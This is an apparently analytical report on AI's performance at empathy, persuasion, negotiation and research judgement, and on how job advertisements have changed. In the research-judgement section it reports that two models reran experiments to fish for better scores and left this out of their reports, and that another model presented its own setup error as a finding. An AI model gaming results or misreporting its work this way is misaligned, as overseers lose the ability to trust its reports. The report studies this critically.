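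Accountability also protects fewer jobs than it may seem to. If an adviser needs an hour to assess a loan application but only five minutes to check a machine's assessment, one accountable adviser can handle as many applications as twelve did before. Five minutes may be too short to notice a bad decision, and the customer would then get very little of the adviser's judgement, even though the adviser is accountable for the decision.

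## How AI systems perform on interpersonal and judgement work

Researchers can test some of these arguments directly. If dealing with people takes knowledge that machines cannot acquire, AI systems should be worse than people at comforting, persuading and advising. If customers value dealing with a human for its own sake, they should turn down a machine's help even when it is as good as a person's.

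Many tests mix the quality of a reply with how readers feel about getting help from a machine. Ratings reflect only the words when readers do not know who wrote the reply, but both when they do. Most of the tests also consist of a few minutes of writing between strangers, so they give little idea of how clients would feel after a year with an AI adviser, or whether it could replace a human one.

### Recognising emotions and writing kind replies

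Language models do well on written tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard multiple-choice tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. They report that the models got 81% right on average, compared with 56% for people. All six models are far behind the best models of late 2026, so current systems would probably do at least as well.

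The models' training data may have included some of the published questions, which would inflate their scores. This would less easily explain another part of the study, in which ChatGPT wrote new versions of the tests and more than 400 people took them. People who did well on the original tests tended to do well on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.46. The two sets were not statistically equivalent in reliability, clarity and realism, though every difference was smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. In the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, Schlegel describes the new tests as equal to the originals in all three respects.

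A test question puts every relevant fact into words, but a bank adviser may have to notice, without being told, that a customer went quiet when the conversation turned to her husband's debts.

Readers also tend to prefer AI's compassionate replies to those written by people. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, showed 556 people short accounts of good and bad experiences, with replies from ChatGPT and from people. The readers preferred ChatGPT's replies and rated them as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders. According to the preprint, *The Kindness Machine*, this also held in an experiment where readers were told who had written each reply.

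Ovsyannikova attributes the result to AI's ability to notice fine details and stay objective, according to the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*. Unlike crisis responders, who answer distressed people all day, a model also doesn't get tired.

The readers in these experiments judged replies to other people's troubles. A crisis responder's job is to keep the caller safe, and a reply can sound kind to an onlooker without doing that. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* similarly argues that researchers in medicine should measure what happens to patients, including missed diagnoses and long-term effects on their relationship with the doctor, as well as whether a reply sounds empathic.

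### The same words with an AI label

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people, using empathic replies written by an AI system and changing only the supposed author. Participants found a reply more empathic and supportive if they believed a person had written it. Because the wording was the same, this is fairly direct evidence that people value human attention for its own sake.

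The label mattered most for replies that shared the person's feelings or expressed care. If this carries over to paid work, a bereavement counsellor is better protected from automation than a bank adviser who explains mortgages. When participants wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a person over AI. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. They valued a human reply enough to wait for it, but the results do not show how much customers would pay for one.

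These findings seem to conflict with the experiment in which readers preferred ChatGPT's replies despite knowing their source. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes two opposing effects: AI's wording raises ratings and the AI label lowers them. If readers rated an unlabelled AI reply 8 out of 10 and a person's reply 6, and the label lowered the AI reply's rating by one point, the AI reply would still rate higher, at 7 to 6. But the same readers might choose to talk to the person if they had to decide before seeing either reply.

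Human workers can lose this advantage too. Participants gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies when they suspected, without any prompting, that AI had helped to write them. A counsellor who uses a chatbot to draft messages to clients may therefore send better messages but get less credit for them. As more people use AI to write, customers may begin to doubt even messages that a person wrote.

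### Persuading strangers

The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled people concerns persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

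Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers instructed the models to rely on information, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found to be the most effective strategy.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
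|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose their topics, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After it, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No human persuader's estimated persuasiveness exceeded the AI average.

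Speed seems to explain most of AI's lead. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, and it did no better or worse than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the AI's checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims was closely related to how far opinions moved.

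The models matched some of the world's best debaters when limited to human speed, and otherwise beat them by supplying more facts. That lead may shrink in a spoken conversation, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, but it could matter a great deal to a bank that sells by chat or e-mail.

The result casts some doubt on the idea that persuasion depends mainly on rapport. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison does not show what would happen if the same person switched from listening to reciting facts.

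Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. A bank could not rely on persuading people with false claims, because it would have to answer for what it said about a loan. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured real donations. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

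Participants might have reacted differently had they known they were talking to a machine, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may care less about whether an argument comes from a human than about whether sympathy does. If so, the preference for a human protects sales jobs from automation less than it protects counselling jobs.

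### Bargaining

In a negotiation, AI systems appear to be better at understanding the other side than at protecting their own interests.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over deals with several terms. When told what the other side wanted, the models represented those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning. They often then offered something the other side valued, but did not consistently ask for something valuable in return. A loan adviser who did the same would correctly see that a customer cared most about low monthly payments, and lower them without asking for a longer term or more security.

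The models' final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. Cosentino and colleagues then required the models to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient. Employers and O*NET treat negotiation as a single skill, yet these models could read other people but lacked much of the ability to use that knowledge to reach a better deal.

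*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites findings that people bargaining with a model can wear it down by persisting, and that models concede where a person would hold out. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports that, in one set of experiments, AI agents reached a deal more often than people did. Some of those extra deals may have happened because the agents conceded too easily.

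Warmth helps AI agents negotiate even when the other party is also an AI. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held a large competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another. They used GPT-4.5 to score how strongly each set of instructions emphasised dominance, and they also measured warmth. Warmth was crucial to success, while dominance helped agents take a larger share of the deals they reached. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) summarises this as a trade-off in which warm agents reached agreement more often and left the other agent more satisfied, but dominant agents did better financially.

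The competition included no human negotiators for comparison, so it cannot show how well the agents performed by human standards. It does show that an employer can make an agent negotiate warmly by instructing it to. Knowing when to ask for warmth and when to ask for toughness may still be a valuable skill, but a company needs fewer people with that skill than it needs negotiators.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries* describes an experiment in which more than 200 participants could have AI advise them in a negotiation or negotiate for them. They preferred the adviser, which left them in control, although they got better results when the AI negotiated.

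### Customer support and job interviews

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as the company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents chose whether to use the suggestions. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled agents, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

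Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often. The assistant had learned from records of past chats, including those of the company's best agents, so it could pass on good ways of calming a customer that those agents might not have been able to explain. This supports the weaker form of the tacit knowledge argument, in which AI can learn a skill once someone records people using it.

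The trial used a language model several generations older than today's, and a person still sent every message. It shows that AI can supply part of an interpersonal skill to people who lack it. This makes inexperienced staff more useful to employers, but also makes experts' skill less scarce.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI that interviewed job applicants on its own. About 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs were randomly assigned a first interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, or were given a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month.

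When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI, whereas people in the experiments on empathy waited for a human. An applicant wants a fair and convenient interview and has little use for the interviewer's sympathy. "Communication" in a recruiter's job advertisement can cover both kinds of conversation, but people's preferences seem to differ between them.

AI took over the interviews, the part of the recruiter's job that involves talking to people, while recruiters still decided whom to hire. Many exposure scores would have suggested the opposite, because they are based on the assumption that live conversation is the part that needs a person.

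### Teammates and leaders

AI can also take a colleague's place. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble work on a product-development problem, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. Some of the individuals and some of the pairs used a chatbot. People who worked alone with the chatbot produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it.

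Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With it, both produced more balanced proposals. In Deming's terms, AI made the colleagues' relative strengths more alike, which lowers the value of social skills. But the trial lasted only a day, and colleagues on a longer project also have to win support for a proposal and carry it out.

Other evidence suggests that social skills remain useful when the teammates are machines. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had people lead groups of AI agents in solving problems. The same people also led several randomly assigned human groups, so the researchers could estimate how much each leader improved a group's results. Leaders' performance with AI agents had a correlation of 0.81 with their estimated effect on human groups.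 Good leaders of either kind of group asked more questions and took turns in conversation more often.

The experiment makes it more plausible that the social skill in Deming's model carries over to AI partners, at least for short problem-solving tasks. An employer might therefore reasonably ask for leadership when advertising a job that mostly involves supervising software. The experiment tested only people leading AI agents, so it doesn't show whether AI could lead people. A manager also has to keep a team together through disappointments and settle quarrels over months, which a short laboratory task does not measure.

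### After months, and face to face

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among respondents from the first three experiments, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points.

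The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it away. Neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. One conversation with either would not be enough for a charity that wants regular donors.

These follow-ups measure how long the effect of one conversation lasts, not the effect of an ongoing relationship. A family doctor or a long-standing bank adviser can draw on years of trust and on knowledge of the client that never appeared in any message. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. They add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the people they tested.

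Face-to-face contact might also give people an advantage over AI systems, since a courtroom lawyer or a nurse can use tone, posture and touch. Some evidence suggests that this advantage is modest for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But video leaves out physical presence, which matters more for helping someone out of bed than for political persuasion.

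### Judgement in research

Much of the newest evidence on judgement comes from AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this ability separately from programming. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one AI chip.

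They recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions. At least two attempted each of eight tasks, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard. The measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result:

Efficiency = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the model needs

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which means it would need about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40 hours. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to a range of roughly 35 to 9 hours. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

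Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the score of an experiment from its description and the results of earlier ones. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of simply guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the best that random variation allows. Prediction of this kind is central to Deming's account of judgement, and the results gave no sign that machines were incapable of it.

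Every task came with a fixed problem and a clear score, so the test leaves out judgement in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's sense, which is deciding what counts as a good result. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the 0.54 figure understates how well the model would compare under equal conditions. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

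The models were worse than the experts at an important kind of judgement, deciding whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

A similar weakness appeared when Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to develop a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After adjusting for training speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and it seems to have copied existing techniques. Fable's method brought no improvement.

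Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. Fable described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye point out that a person would therefore have to check all the work, which reduces the benefit of delegating it.

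The two studies are compatible because their tasks had different requirements. In *TasteVal*, a researcher could succeed by combining and adjusting known methods, which is what the models did. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so the benchmark provides no evidence that people are more inventive. Epoch's test required an invention, but it compared the models with one successful human paper, not with what a typical researcher would have produced in the same time.

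Models also have difficulty judging which research is worth doing. Anthropic asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of human researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers in 60% of cases, while Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree in 77%. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. Because the choices are scored against researchers' opinions, a model could lose points for a correct choice if the researchers were wrong.

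AI models showed a similar pattern on ordinary office work at Epoch. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

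Hong and colleagues treat anything short of 100% as a failure, because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. Newer models still fall short of that standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models in the title and four others, and none did the work well enough to meet the standard for employees. But Epoch has dropped basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

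## How job advertisements have changed since generative AI arrived

Employers mention soft skills in job advertisements more often than they used to, but the increase began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The clearest recent pattern is that firms that hire AI specialists ask for problem-solving and analytical thinking in their non-AI jobs more often than other firms do, and in the United States they ask for customer service less often. Customer service is largely an interpersonal skill, so counting all soft skills together would hide this difference. It is uncertain whether generative AI caused either pattern, because interest rates rose and hiring slowed in the same period.

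### A rise that began before ChatGPT

Green's study of ten countries covers the period before generative AI arrived. It compares advertisements from 2021 and 2022 with older ones, which the OECD dates to 2012–13 in the English-speaking countries and 2018–19 in the others. In the occupations most exposed to AI, the share of advertisements asking for at least one cognitive skill rose by eight percentage points, as did the share asking for attitudes such as self-motivation. The share asking for social skills rose by more than six points.

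The increases were similar in occupations with little exposure to AI, so most of the rise probably had causes other than AI. To attribute an increase in soft skills in advertisements between 2018 and 2024 to AI, a researcher therefore has to show that the rise sped up or that it was larger where employers used AI.

Green compared similar workplaces, calculating each one's exposure from the jobs it had advertised in the earlier period. A workplace one standard deviation more exposed than another, roughly the difference between a law office full of secretaries and clerks and a nail salon, reduced its requests for cognitive skills by just over three percentage points relative to the other. Requests for originality fell in particular. Exposure reduced requests for communication less, so before generative AI it seems to have reduced requests for thinking more than requests for dealing with people.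 Later data from firms that hire AI specialists suggest the opposite.

### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

*Complement or substitute?* (Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 30 million advertisements from 2018 to 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. It counted an advertisement as an AI role if it listed at least one specific AI skill, such as TensorFlow (a programming library) or prompt engineering. This measure identifies firms that build AI systems or hire people to install them. A bank whose staff all use a chatbot would count as having no AI if it had never advertised for an AI specialist.

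The researchers sorted other skills into seven "complementary" groups, which they expected AI to make more valuable, and four "substitutable" groups, which they expected AI to replace:

- Complementary: analytical thinking, digital literacy, resilience, technical proficiency, ethics, working with others, and self-efficiency (self-motivation and self-discipline, for example).
- Substitutable: summary and reporting, language and text review, customer service, and office and financial administration.

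They chose these groups from earlier literature before looking at the advertisements. That literature had also suggested that AI could replace basic data skills, information management and forecasting, but they left these skills out because they expected AI roles to require them too. This removed some of the skills most likely to contradict the pattern they expected. The group names are therefore predictions, and a rise in "complementary" skills does not by itself show that those skills complement AI.

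Some groups also contain skills that their names do not suggest. In the "resilience" group, the most common skill is tactfulness, which appeared in about 129,000 advertisements, compared with 63,000 for resilience itself. "Language and text review" consists mostly of requests for English or speaking several languages.

#### What AI roles ask for and what they pay

The next table shows two comparisons, both holding education, experience, occupation, industry, region and year constant. The middle column compares AI roles with other jobs. The last column compares pay between AI roles that ask for the skill and AI roles that do not, using 9,990 advertisements. The percentages are calculated from the study's coefficients.

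| Skill group | Odds that an AI role asks for it, compared with other jobs | Pay in AI roles that ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical proficiency | 27% higher | No clear difference |
| Self-efficiency | 25% higher | 6% lower |
| Analytical thinking | 19% higher | 4% lower |
| Resilience | 12% higher | 5% higher |
| Working with others | 12% higher | No clear difference |
| Digital literacy | No clear difference | 10% lower |
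| Ethics | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The study's abstract is more optimistic than these results. It lists digital literacy among the skills that AI roles are more likely to require, but the regression found no difference, and other jobs require it more often in the raw figures. It also reports "meaningful wage premiums" for complementary skills, particularly in managerial, sales and finance roles, but only resilience has a clear premium. AI roles that ask for at least one complementary skill pay about 4% less than those that ask for none.

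Mäkelä and colleagues had too few salaries to estimate premiums for separate occupations. For management and for business and finance, they instead chart salaries without adjusting for experience or anything else. Pay is the most direct test of complementarity, so these results give the idea little support. The one premium they did find may exist partly because employers pay more for tact.

The extra demand for interpersonal skills also varies by occupation. Among managers, advertisements for AI roles have 22% higher odds of asking for the ability to work with others than advertisements for other roles. Among sales staff the odds are 17% lower, although sales advertisements for AI roles are much more likely to ask for analytical thinking.

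Longer lists of requirements could partly explain why AI roles ask for complementary skills more often. When Mäkelä and colleagues compared advertisements that listed the same number of skills, AI roles became less likely than other jobs to ask for complementary skills. They argue that this adjustment makes any two groups of skills look more opposed, because every AI skill then takes the place of another skill. They are right about the arithmetic, and the same problem affects skill degrees. It may also explain why Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues found that the share of social skills fell slightly in roles that began to require generative AI.

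#### Other jobs in the same firms

Mäkelä and colleagues also examined whether AI affects jobs that do not involve AI skills. Across American firms in 2024, those with more AI roles asked for complementary skills more often in their other advertisements (coefficient 0.075) and for substitutable skills less often (−0.09). The size of these coefficients is hard to interpret because the AI measure is described as the number of AI roles in the paper's main text but as their share in the appendix.

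A second set of estimates, covering 2018 to 2024, is clearer. The table shows the percentage-point difference in the share of non-AI advertisements asking for each type of skill when AI roles' share of all advertisements is one percentage point higher.

| Comparison | Type of skill | United States | United Kingdom | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between firms | Complementary | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
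| | Substitutable | −0.8 | Not clear | Not clear |
| Between industries | Complementary | +10.8 | +6.1 | +7.9 |
| | Substitutable | −3.7 | Not clear | Not clear |
| Between regions | Complementary | +4.5 | Not clear | +18.2 |
| | Substitutable | −1.5 | Not clear | +4.0 |

The association with complementary skills appears in almost every comparison. But the fall in substitutable skills is clear only in the United States, and in the regions of Australia and New Zealand these skills became more common where there were more AI roles. The abstract nevertheless reports both trends in all the countries. The regional figure of 18 points is also implausibly large for one extra AI role per hundred advertisements, and it is based on only 62 observations.

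Most of the American fall in substitutable skills comes from customer service. About 2.6 million advertisements mention it, four times as many as mention any other skill in the substitutable groups. When Mäkelä and colleagues left it out, only a very small negative relationship remained among American firms. The rise in complementary skills comes mainly from problem-solving and analytical thinking.

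American firms with more AI roles ask more for thinking skills and less for customer service. Customer service is a common kind of interpersonal work, in which agents spend the day listening, explaining and calming people down. The study's labels obscure this by making the results look like a rise in human skills and a fall in mechanical ones. If AI did cause the fall, it replaced some of the work that older automation scores treated as protected.

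### Advertising different jobs or rewriting the same ones

Employers can respond to AI by advertising fewer of the jobs it can help with, or by advertising the same jobs with different tasks. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these responses in 9.37 million American advertisements, which they had scored one by one for exposure to generative AI. They sorted the advertisements into groups with the same occupation, industry and seniority, and compared each quarter with 2021. The change in average exposure has three parts:

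Change = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × E₀ + Σ w₀ × (E₁ − E₀) + Σ (w₁ − w₀) × (E₁ − E₀)

Here w is a group's share of all advertisements and E is its average exposure, with subscript 0 for 2021 and 1 for the later quarter. The first part is the effect of hiring for different jobs, the second is the effect of rewriting jobs, and the third is the effect of both happening to the same job.

Suppose a bank advertises for only two jobs:

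| Job | Share in 2021 | Exposure in 2021 | Share later | Exposure later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit analyst | 50% | 0.6 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Branch adviser | 50% | 0.2 | 60% | 0.2 |

Average exposure falls from 0.40 to 0.32. It would have fallen by 0.04 if the bank had only changed its mix of jobs, and by 0.05 if it had only rewritten the analyst's job. These add up to 0.09, 0.01 more than the actual fall, because the bank now advertises less often for the job it rewrote. The third part is therefore +0.01.

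In the real data, hiring for different jobs accounted for 52% of the movement from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, rewriting for 39% and the combination for 9%. These percentages compare the sizes of the three movements and ignore their direction. In the bank example, they would be 40%, 50% and 10%, even though the combination pushed exposure up. It is therefore only roughly true that 39% of the fall came from rewriting.

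Average exposure fell only slightly, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. It is as if, out of every 200 tasks, employers had replaced three that a language model could speed up with three that it could not. Rewriting mattered most for jobs of intermediate seniority, where it accounted for 45% of the change, compared with 24% for senior jobs and 18% for junior ones.

#### Whether the rewritten jobs involve more contact with people

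If AI were pushing people towards interpersonal work, the change should appear in the rewritten jobs. For example, an employer might stop asking an analyst to write reports and ask for more time with clients instead. Wang and colleagues do not report whether this happened, and a fall in exposure is not enough to establish it.

The instructions to the language model required it to label any task with substantial in-person interaction as unexposed. If a bank replaced "write credit reports" with "meet business customers" in a job advertisement, the job's exposure would fall under this rule. It would fall just as much if the bank wrote "inspect properties offered as security", which needs no particular soft skill. If the bank wrote "answer customers' e-mails" instead, the job would become more interpersonal, but its exposure might not fall at all, because the instructions give drafting e-mails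 as a typical exposed task.

The researchers could probably answer the question with the data. They could check whether tasks matched to common skills, which include many soft skills, became more frequent within the same occupation, industry and level of seniority. They could then read a sample to see which tasks had replaced which.

Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, come closer to measuring skills. They found that generative AI reduced demand for workers and skill requirements in jobs made up of structured cognitive tasks. In jobs where people work with AI, demand rose and the required skills became more complex. According to *Enhance or Eliminate?*, an article about the study, the researchers used nearly all US vacancies from 2019 to March 2025, and the largest reductions were in finance and technology.

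These results suggest that AI is dividing jobs into simpler and more demanding ones, which fits Autor and Thompson's argument that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. But more complex requirements do not necessarily include more soft skills. For example, an employer can add statistics and data protection law to an advertisement without asking for more empathy or judgement.

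### Interest rates as a rival explanation

Hiring in finance and technology is also sensitive to interest rates. In *Looking for the ladder*, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, Iscenko and Millet (2026) therefore argue that researchers who compare exposed and unexposed jobs before and after November 2022 may be measuring the effect of higher rates. They point out that occupations exposed to AI are concentrated in information, finance and professional services, and that advertisements for them began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, at about the time the US Federal Reserve started raising rates sharply.

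Wang and colleagues' own figures support part of this objection. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, and more than a third of its fall from then to mid-2025 had happened by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Among senior jobs, hiring began to shift away from exposed work in the second quarter of 2022, so generative AI is unlikely to have started the shift.

To test the objection, Wang and colleagues repeated their calculation within each industry. If higher rates cut all hiring in finance by 20%, they argue, the mix of jobs within finance should stay the same. The shift in hiring shrank but did not disappear, and the estimate for rewritten jobs hardly changed. This test accounts for differences between industries but not within them. A bank short of money, for example, may stop hiring analysts for new projects long before it stops replacing branch staff.

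The evidence on rewriting is harder to explain by interest rates, because a bank has no obvious reason to change an analyst's tasks when borrowing costs more. The timing also fits AI better, as this part of the change was close to zero until the third quarter of 2023. However, average exposure then dropped by 0.016 in a single quarter, more than the whole difference between the periods before and after ChatGPT. New tools usually spread through organisations more gradually. A change in the websites where Lightcast collects advertisements could also cause a sudden drop.

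Researchers disagree about whether AI has reduced the number of job advertisements. Liu, Wang and Yu used 285 million American advertisements to compare occupations that were about equally exposed to generative AI but differed in how easily it could replace the worker. They report that advertisements fell for the more replaceable occupations. This comparison makes interest rates a less likely explanation for the fall, unless firms also cut the more replaceable jobs first when borrowing costs rise.

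Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on advertisements or layoffs in the more exposed occupations. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) points out that hiring has slowed overall since ChatGPT's release. A fall in advertisements for exposed jobs is therefore evidence about AI only if it is larger than the fall elsewhere.

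Generative AI could change the content of jobs without changing their number. Wang and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked surveys of chatbot use to official records. It found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours, but that workplaces that adopted them reorganised tasks.

### Firms and advertisements that differed to begin with

Firms that hire AI specialists differ from other firms in ways that affect their advertisements. Suppose one retailer runs a chain of shops and another sells only online. The online retailer hires more AI engineers and analysts, and far fewer shop assistants. Across the two firms, hiring AI engineers would correlate with more requests for analytical thinking and fewer for customer service, even if AI had not changed any job at either company.

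Mäkelä and colleagues' comparison of firms could have this problem. Their analysis of non-AI jobs adjusted for year, industry and the number of advertisements, but not for the occupations a firm was hiring for or the experience it wanted. They acknowledge that the association may simply reflect differences in the combinations of skills and technology that firms need. A better test would follow the same firms over time and compare advertisements for the same occupation before and after each firm started using AI.

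Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared employment at firms that adopted generative AI with employment at firms that did not, using résumé data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply relative to firms that had not adopted. Wang and colleagues add that slower hiring, rather than more people leaving, explains most of the fall. Firms choose when to adopt, so a company that already planned to hire fewer juniors might have bought AI tools for that reason. Iscenko and Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen about equally since 2022.

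If firms do advertise fewer junior jobs, the average advertisement will list more soft skills even if no employer changes the requirements for any job. In Deming's data, 22% of advertisements that required no experience listed decision-making, compared with 50% of those that required five years. If a firm posts equal numbers of each, 36% of its advertisements list decision-making. If it cuts junior hiring until a third of its advertisements are for beginners, the figure rises to 41%. This rise comes entirely from the change in the mix of jobs, but a reader could mistake it for evidence that AI had made judgement more important in each job.

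Changes in the sources of advertisements can look like changes in employers' demands. Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, report that mentions of routine work such as data entry have declined, and forecast growth in a category that combines communication with analytical and ethical skills. They pooled about 158,000 advertisements from twelve public data sets and the job listings of a humanitarian website. One data set covers general American jobs from 2019, and another covers only business analysts' jobs from 2024. Business analysts do more analysis and less data entry than the average worker, so such a trend could appear even if employers' demands had stayed the same.

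Comparing advertisements from the same firm for the same occupation over time would remove these differences in the mix of jobs. However, an employer that starts drafting its advertisements with a language model may still add soft skills that nobody at the firm had thought to ask for.
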